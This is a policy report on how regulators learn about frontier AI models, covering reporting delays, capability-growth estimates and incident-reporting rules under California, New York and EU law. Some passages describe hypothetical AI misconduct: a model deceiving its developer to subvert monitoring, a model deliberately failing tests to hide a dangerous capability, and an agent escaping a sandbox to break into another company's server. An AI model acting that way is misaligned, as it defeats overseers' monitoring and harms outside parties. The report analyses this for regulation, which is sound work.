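# How regulators learn what frontier AI systems can do, and how soon

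## What do regulators need to know about frontier AI, and why does timing matter?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, search other people's software for weaknesses and help plan a biology experiment. In this report, "developers" means the companies that train these models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), not firms that only build products on top of them. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate developers, but officials depend on those same companies for most of their information, which quickly goes out of date.

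*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because regulators have to choose which models to watch before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. But it also makes the definition too loose for a statute, as the paper acknowledges, so lawmakers have instead used the amount of computing power that goes into training. President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*), and California and New York later wrote the same number into law. Developers have to budget for computing power in advance, so they know before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold.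 However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model trained next year could therefore stay well below the threshold and still match one that only just crosses it this year.

### Who can demand answers

| Public body | Role | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Yes. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine |
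| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports under the state law SB 53 | Developers must file; the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties |
| New York's office within the Department of Financial Services | Receives reports under the RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers must file; the state can seek penalties |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce | Tests models, chiefly for national-security risks | No. It works by agreement |
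| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models and studies safeguards | No. It works by agreement |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Polices what companies tell investors | Yes, but the disclosure standard is what matters to an investor |

CAISI and AISI are testing institutes, not regulators. With the partial exception of the AI Office, the bodies best equipped to understand a model generally cannot require developers to give them access to it.

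### What the developer learns, and when

A developer has to settle the chips, data and budget before it can start a training run. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* points out that companies therefore already have this information, and suggests that the government should have it at least a month before training. During the run, the developer can test unfinished versions and see abilities appear, including some that nobody planned.

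The developer then tests the model internally. Staff and invited outsiders try to make it do harmful things, which is called red-teaming. The developer learns from this testing how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle, whether it can tell a test from real work, and how easily an attacker can get around its safeguards.

Companies then use many models internally before anyone outside can use them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe the privileged jobs such models do: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic's Mythos, they note, was widely used inside the company late in its development, and Anthropic estimated that a preview version gave its staff an average fourfold productivity gain. Internal deployment yields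 knowledge that tests do not, because the model is doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published voluntarily, illustrates how closely a developer can track that work. OpenAI's agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

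Once a model is released, the public starts using it and the developer gets a different kind of evidence. The developer can see from its logs who uses the model, what they use it for, and who is trying to misuse it. Later updates involve further training, new tools and changes to safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the risk assessment when they learn something significant about a released model, since new techniques can make an old model more capable.

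People who follow the news first learn about a model at release, after the developer has tested it and quite possibly used it for some time. Outsiders can't easily tell how far behind this leaves them, but one recent study gives some indication. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the evidence included three internal models better than any the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up the development of AI.) According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7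 times in its published system card for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 and attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its data. That difference is small given METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but outsiders could not have worked out METR's better-informed figure themselves.

A regulator who wanted the full technical state of a developer's models would need six kinds of information. Capabilities are what a model can do with the right tools and enough time. Behaviour is what it tends to do, whether or not it is asked, including whether it deceives users or strays outside its task. Safeguards are the measures that keep it from doing harm, such as trained refusals and monitoring software, along with the record of how well they have withstood attacks. Security concerns theft, especially of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Use covers who runs the model and for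 what, inside and outside the company. Compute is the processing power used to train and run it.

Kolt and colleagues ask for most of this and add near misses. Charnock and colleagues want finer detail on internal use, including how long models run without human steering, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to a training pipeline a human expert reviews. Some of these answers stay accurate for a while, but others soon go out of date. At OpenAI, daily agent use by a researcher at the 90th percentile, valued at list prices, reached $23,000 in October, 105% more than in September, so a description of internal use that was accurate in September was badly out of date a month later.

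### Why the regulator starts behind

An AI developer has the model's weights, the logs and the people who built it. Aircraft makers have the same kind of inside knowledge, but aviation regulators can make sweeping inspections of new technology, as Kolt and colleagues point out, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Nothing so thorough has existed for AI, and early drafts of the EU AI Act did not mention general-purpose models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the US government directly helped fund and develop earlier technologies, which gave it an insight into them that it lacks with AI. Companies may also keep quiet about advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and about incidents to protect their reputations.

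Public information about frontier models has also become scarcer. Mulani and Whittlestone observed that developers used to publish a model's design and compute along with the model, until OpenAI declined to do so for GPT-4. They also predicted that the more testing a company does before release, the longer a new capability will exist before the public learns of it.

A regulator cannot formally demand the test results of a model it does not know exists. A training run has no public name, and a model deployed only internally has no outside users to talk about it. METR saw Anthropic's unreleased results because Anthropic invited it to. A regulator with the right powers can partly get around not knowing which models exist by asking an open question, such as which models above a certain size the company has trained. But the answer covers only models trained up to that day, the company decides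 what counts as a separate model, and the regulator has to think to ask again.

### Where the delay builds up

The reporting delay is the time between an event, or a capability's first appearance, and the day a regulator learns of it. Part of that time passes before the developer notices. A capability goes unnoticed if nobody tests for it, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

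Then the developer has to decide whether to report. Its engineers and lawyers may disagree about whether an event meets a legal definition, and it has commercial reasons to take its time. Sending the report is usually quicker than deciding, and statutory deadlines mostly apply after the developer knows it has something to report.

Last, the regulator has to understand the report. Strictly, the delay ends when the report arrives, but the time spent interpreting it should count too, because an official who cannot yet interpret it has learned little. This can take a long time. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, with the company's cooperation, and at the end both METR and Anthropic researchers were still significantly unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A regulator may also have few people for this work. The UK pilot that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed would have had a staff of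 three.

### What a delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the models change. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/4) over a delay of L months. The table shows the growth for doubling times of three, four and seven months. Seven months is METR's older estimate, and three is a hypothetical further speed-up.

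| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

In the middle column, a developer whose best model could manage ten-hour tasks on the day of the event would have one managing 17-hour tasks three months later and 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, after a year. Because this growth is exponential, each month of delay lets task length grow by the same 19%, whether an engineer takes that month to notice the event or an official takes it to read the filing. Cutting a filing deadline from fifteen days to three avoids about 7% growth, while taking two months to notice the event allows 41%.

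The four-month doubling time comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account of METR's chart on 20 November. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025. On 29 November, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the chart depends on uncertain estimates of human working time in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time matters more here because the effect of a delay depends only on the growth rate. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the yearly growth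 factor from 8 to between 6.6 and 10. One possible bias remains untested. METR may have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

The horizon is much weaker as a measure of risk. It is based on a 50% success rate, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter. It also favours tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reports that when METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR's running chart, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only public models, sometimes well after their release, so it doesn't show what unreleased models can do.

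Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, objects to measuring task difficulty by the logarithm of human time. He refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty rises much less between tasks that take people 3 minutes and 30 minutes than between tasks that take 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This problem mostly affects comparisons of past models, because he finds that difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, and the leading models have already passed that range.

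Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that on real research work inside OpenAI and Google, models handle far shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. He looks mainly at 80% success, where OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October. He is probably right about the level, but the growth rate is less clear. Besides the figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Logistic curves through those four percentages imply that agents could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time in March, and tasks of a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. At 80% success, the same curves show almost no change in task length, which supports Naam. (These curves are my own crude estimate,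 not OpenAI's, and each is fitted to only two points.) So eightfold growth a year may be a fair guess for what models can sometimes do, which is enough for some dangers because an attacker can try again, but it is much too high for what models do dependably.

Delay also matters because harm can occur in the meantime and some steps are hard to reverse. If an AI agent is loose in someone else's network, a two-day delay matters because of what the agent does in those two days, not because horizons grow by 1%. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, nobody may be able to verify that every copy is gone, and governments might pass a point of no return without recognising it. How close any such model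 is remains hotly contested. Either way, a regulator can ask for changes if it hears of a training run beforehand, but it cannot recall the weights once they are public.

### Five tests for a channel

The channels through which regulators learn about frontier AI differ in five ways, and speed alone does not make a channel useful. Timeliness is the total delay, including the time it takes to notice and understand the information. Depth is how much regulators learn about the technical state of frontier AI, and whether they receive the evidence along with the conclusions. Independent checking means that someone other than the developer has tested the claims. Coverage of unreleased models determines whether regulators learn about models that are not yet on sale. Finally, the recipient must be able to act. Kolt and colleagues name four requirements for this: the security to protect sensitive material,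 the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence.

METR's assessment at Anthropic is a good test case, although METR is not a public body. METR published its report quickly, a week after its work inside the company ended. But the change of pace it describes dates from around October 2025, and a change in a trend takes time to recognise. METR drew on training data, staff interviews and unreleased models, so it got both depth and coverage. Its ability to check the company is more doubtful. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), groups like METR get access at the company's discretion, and critics ask how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic also had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,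 on the ground that the evidence could speed up other developers. A regulator who read the report on 5 November therefore got the conclusion but had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, and METR has no power to order anything.

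## What must developers report after something goes wrong?

Three laws require companies that train frontier models to tell a public body when something has gone wrong. The EU AI Act has applied to developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three set short deadlines, but only for events that count as incidents, and very few events do under the two American laws.

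### The rules side by side

The American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace it entirely with California's law. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's text, which is why the two laws are similar. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

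Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025, sets a deadline in days for each type of harm. Developers that have not signed the code must still report, but they have no fixed deadline.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
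|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models with a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
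| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under the code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms |
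| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; 24-hour notices go to police or another suitable authority | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notices as in California | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who else may see it | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | Authorities bound by the Act's confidentiality rules |
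| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both American states require every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but they can fine only "large" developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with a huge training run and few customers could therefore fail to report an incident without being fined under either law. New York's original bill had much higher fines, of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

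### What counts as a critical safety incident

New York copied California's definition. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" it is under. This has to happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

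The harm clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

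These thresholds lead to some odd results. Suppose a frontier model helps someone make a nerve agent, and he kills ten people with it. If nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, the developer could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, because ten is fewer than 50. The wording does leave some room to argue that a catastrophic risk materialised but did less damage than it might have. An autonomous cyberattack that destroys $900 million of data and injures nobody also falls below the thresholds. The EU's list has no such minimum, so even a single death must be reported if the model led to it, directly or indirectly.

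Only the deception clause doesn't require harm, so it is the only one that can warn a state before anyone is hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer, but not when it lies to a customer or breaks a rule openly. The clause excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion doesn't seem to apply to an agent that tricks its monitors during a test of its hacking skills, because that test had another purpose. The episode must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The laws provide no measure of that increase, and the developer is the first to judge it.

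Both laws cover unreleased models. The definition doesn't require a model to be on sale, and the reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. Developers don't have to report incidents with models below the computing threshold, although California encourages them to. This exemption will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower chapter, which protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents. Under that definition, a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. The California Legislature did not use this broader wording for developers' reports.

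New York also started with a broader list. A January 2026 summary in the National Law Review includes theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. These events did not have to involve death or injury, though the original bill did require them to show an increased risk of critical harm. The final text replaced this list with California's but kept the 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's.

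### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it but doesn't define discovery. A company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers agreed that the facts met the law's definition of an incident, even if its engineers had known those facts for weeks.

New York's wording makes this argument harder. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The statute doesn't specify which date applies if they differ. A November 2026 compliance guide in the National Law Review advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation, and to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them. Such records would also help the state prove that a report was late. The reasonable-belief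 standard may well speed up reporting more than the shorter deadline does, because the deadline saves 12 days and an internal investigation can easily take longer than that.

The 24-hour rule has a gap. It covers only "a critical safety incident" that threatens to kill or seriously injure someone very soon, and most of the definition of such an incident requires that someone has already been harmed. If a terrorist group stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, the 24-hour duty would not, on a literal reading, apply until the first person was hurt. Any responsible company would call the police anyway, but lawmakers presumably meant the rule to cover such a case.

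When the rule applies, the developer sends the urgent notice to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects incident reports. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing DIGIT's website, reports that in New York the urgent notice does not replace the 72-hour report.

The reports can be very short. Both states require a reporting mechanism that covers four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Neither law specifically requires the developer to attach logs, give the model's test results or describe a remedy. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, but doesn't have to. Signatories to the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while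 an incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office should therefore eventually learn why an incident happened, which a state report may not explain.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer sells its model in Europe and the United States and has signed the EU code. Hackers copy the model's weights, but nobody is hurt. In California and New York this is not a critical safety incident, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. The harm clause doesn't cover it either, even if the weights are themselves property worth more than $1 billion, because that clause requires the model to have done one of the listed things, and here hackers took the weights. Under the EU code, the developer must report the theft within five days, because the code counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

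If the thieves use the model to injure someone six months later, the theft becomes reportable in both states. But the developer must first learn of the injury and have reason to think it resulted from the theft, and it has no logs from a copy running on someone else's computers. A state could therefore wait six months or more for a report of a theft that the developer knew about within days, and the report could still be on time.

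In the second case, testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company stops the test and locks the model away. None of the three laws treats this as an incident, because all that has happened is that the company has learned what the model can do. That capability is arguably the most important fact a regulator could want to know about the model, but the regulator can learn of it, if at all, only through the duties that apply when nothing has gone wrong.

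The answer might change if the model had hidden the ability, for example by deliberately failing earlier tests. That would deceive the developer, and a biology test isn't designed to elicit deception. The developer would then have to decide whether failing a test on purpose amounts to subverting its "controls or monitoring". It probably does if the company relies on that test to decide who may use the model, but neither law settles the question.

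The third case resembles several real incidents of 2026. A developer gives an agent a programming task on a closed network. The agent finds a way out, breaks into another company's server, reads some files and leaves. The loss-of-control clause requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't cover this case, though most people would call it a loss of control. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of things that can make a risk catastrophic, but the damage here is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer must still report the incident under the deception clause if the agent disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitoring and the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the agent left through a hole that nobody was watching, the developer probably has no duty to report, even though the break-in at the other company is the same.

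In Europe, the five-day rule would apply if the break-in was serious enough, and the developer is again the first to decide whether it was. It is also less clear whether the EU duty applies at all if only the developer's own staff use the model, since the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market.

### Who gets to read the reports

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or a rival company cannot obtain one through a records request. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a fair point, because an accurate report might describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed.

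Sharing reports within government is optional. California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Foreign governments aren't on that list, so the EU's AI Office has no obvious way to get a Californian report. New York's office may share more broadly, with "other governmental entities". CAISI, the federal institute best able to understand such a report, will see one only if a state official or the developer chooses to send it.

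California will publish yearly summaries of the incident data from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Both states must anonymize and combine the data. Anonymizing it will be difficult because so few companies train models of this size that any detail could identify the company.

As of August 2026, California's incident reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gave no count or summary of the reports filed. It linked to a secure portal where developers and members of the public could file them. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little had gone wrong, that developers were not reporting, or that what went wrong didn't meet the definition.

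### New York's new office

How useful New York's shorter deadline is will depend on the office that reads the reports, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that the office had just hired its first full-time employee, a little over three months before the law takes effect. A levy on large developers will fund the office, so its budget need not compete with other state spending. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new $55 million state research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. On 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

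DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November, and large developers must register there by 1 January 2027. Registration covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. The three contacts may be the most useful part, because an official with an urgent question will know whom to call. But the statute's list for the form does not include the company's models, so DIGIT could register every large developer and still not know which unreleased models they are running.

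### The federal gap

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. In a September 2026 explainer, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA found no broad requirement in American law for a company to disclose that its model had deceived users, evaded restrictions or got into other computer systems, unless the behaviour had already caused concrete harm.

Several general laws cover parts of the problem. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products, and prosecutors could try to apply fraud or computer-crime laws. These laws apply when something affects data, investors or consumers, and alarming behaviour in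 a test may affect none of them. As CNA notes, a company that discovers such behaviour may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

The FTC and prosecutors also tend to get involved late, because somebody has to give them a reason to investigate a company's conduct. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour earlier, but none is law yet.

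California and New York can each recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead of the state one. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it, but California would not. If Congress acted, California's Office of Emergency Services could therefore receive less information than it does now.

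### Are the triggers too narrow?

There is a reasonable case for narrow triggers, such as death or injury. Developers run enormous numbers of agent sessions, and many involve a small lie or an attempt to get around a restriction. If each one required a report, an office with a handful of staff would spend its time on trivial reports and might miss an important one. Death and injury are also easier to recognise than "dangerous behaviour", so companies and officials would argue less about what counts. And a government database describing every developer's unfixed weaknesses would attract hackers.

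California's lawmakers also wanted a modest law. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor, with transparency as the main tool. The final law is somewhat broader because it lowered that draft's threshold for a catastrophe, which was more than 100 deaths. In the law's findings, lawmakers also wrote that they did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier.

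These arguments are strong for odd behaviour by agents, which is common and hard to classify, but weak for stolen weights. Only a few companies have frontier weights to steal, a theft would be a major event, and one more short form would add little work for a company already dealing with a break-in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU code, which already commits them to report such thefts within five days, whether or not anyone gets hurt. California seems to gain little by waiting for an injury before it requires a report.

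Narrow triggers also fit badly with the lawmakers' purpose. SB 53's findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A report due only after someone has died or been injured comes too late for that. If 50 people died in an attack, officials would hear about it from hospitals and the news, though they might not learn that an AI model was involved. They are much less likely to hear about a near miss, which is why Kolt and colleagues want developers to report those too. The law's deception clause already has a trigger that doesn't depend on injury, a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could apply the same test to stolen weights and to agents that break into other people's systems, though it would be vague.

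New York may be able to widen its reporting without a new statute. DIGIT can make rules, and the New York State Senate allowed it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, but it might be able to require separate reports on other events, though a developer could challenge such a rule in court. DIGIT can also recommend changes to the law in its yearly report. California has a yearly review too, but the California Legislature limited it to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so it need not consider what counts as an incident.

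## What must developers report when nothing has gone wrong?

Incident reports cover accidents and break-ins. When a model is working as intended, regulators depend on reporting duties that take effect on a set date, at release, or once training passes a certain amount of computing power. In California and New York, most of these duties apply at release, and a quarterly filing covers internal use before then. The EU requires a short notice around the start of training and a detailed report when the model reaches the market. Illinois will have rules similar to California's and New York's from January 2027 and will add independent audits a year later.

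### Frameworks and release reports

Large developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, must publish a frontier AI framework, their own written procedure for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York's list of topics is the same.

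An official can learn from a framework what the company plans to do if a model becomes dangerous, but not whether any model has. Still, the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

The second document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, most of which a customer could find on the product page. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this information.

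Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, and send it to outside testers, before a transparency report is due. The developer also decides what counts as a substantial modification, since its framework must explain how it makes that judgement. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Neither state's law expressly entitles officials to read the full version.

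### What a quarterly summary contains

The quarterly summary is the only scheduled filing in either state that covers models not yet on sale. Large developers must send the state a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The laws specify almost nothing else about its contents. A developer could apparently comply with one page stating that it had assessed the risks under its framework and found them low. It would not have to name the models, describe what they can do, say how many people or agents use them, or attach a test result.

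The word "any" weakens the duty further. A developer must summarise the assessments it has made, but neither law separately requires it to make one each quarter. It must also follow its framework, which has to cover the risks of internal use. But if the framework provides for an assessment every six months, the developer may have nothing to summarise in alternate quarters.

California also lets the developer replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, without needing anyone's approval. The Attorney General could argue in court that a yearly summary is not reasonable, but that would take time and the result is uncertain. New York allows a different schedule only if DIGIT, the office that will receive the summaries, agrees to it. DIGIT could therefore ask for more detail in return for a slower schedule.

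The developer's framework must also cover how it reviews its assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or the importance of the work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that New York's original bill lacked "adequate specificity", but the version she then signed copied the phrase "use it extensively internally" from California.

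In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that the state receives no underlying test data, methods or raw logs, and cannot independently check a summary. They also describe how an assessment can go out of date. If a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools, the model may be much more capable by March, even if the company considered each change too small to report. The next summary could still describe the January assessment.

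Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that wrote "low risk" in its summary when its own tests showed high risk could be fined if the state saw the test results.

Kwon and Casper treat the two states' rules on sharing reports with other parts of government as similar, but the rules differ on internal-use summaries. California's clause covers incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries. California's law also restricts access to officials who need to know. New York's clause includes the summaries, so CAISI, the federal testing institute, could receive one from New York but has no clear route to the Californian copy. California's yearly public report on incidents doesn't have to mention the summaries either, so the public may never learn what they contain.

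### Illinois and its audits

Law firms disagree about when the duties in the Illinois law, SB 315, begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), published before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028 as the start date for both transparency reporting and audits. Wilson Sonsini says that most provisions start in January 2027 and only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028.

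The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the only developer duties it delays until 2028 are the framework and the audit. Transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports and registration therefore all start in 2027. A transparency report must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, even though Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This should make little practical difference to companies that already have a framework for California.

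A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

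The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must describe any material departures from these duties and assess the company's internal controls, but need not test a model. A company whose framework sets a very high threshold for danger could pass easily. Even so, the audit closes part of the gap that Kwon and Casper describe, because someone outside the company can compare a summary with the assessment behind it.

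State officials will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what it shows them. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report could arrive in late 2028 or even 2029.

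### The EU's notice and Model Report

The EU's first reporting duty starts much earlier than any filing about a particular model that the three states require. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links this rule to developers allocating computing power in advance. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations already knows that it will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the two weeks should start before training does.

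The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer can argue at the same time that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The notice can't include much about capabilities, because the model may not exist yet.

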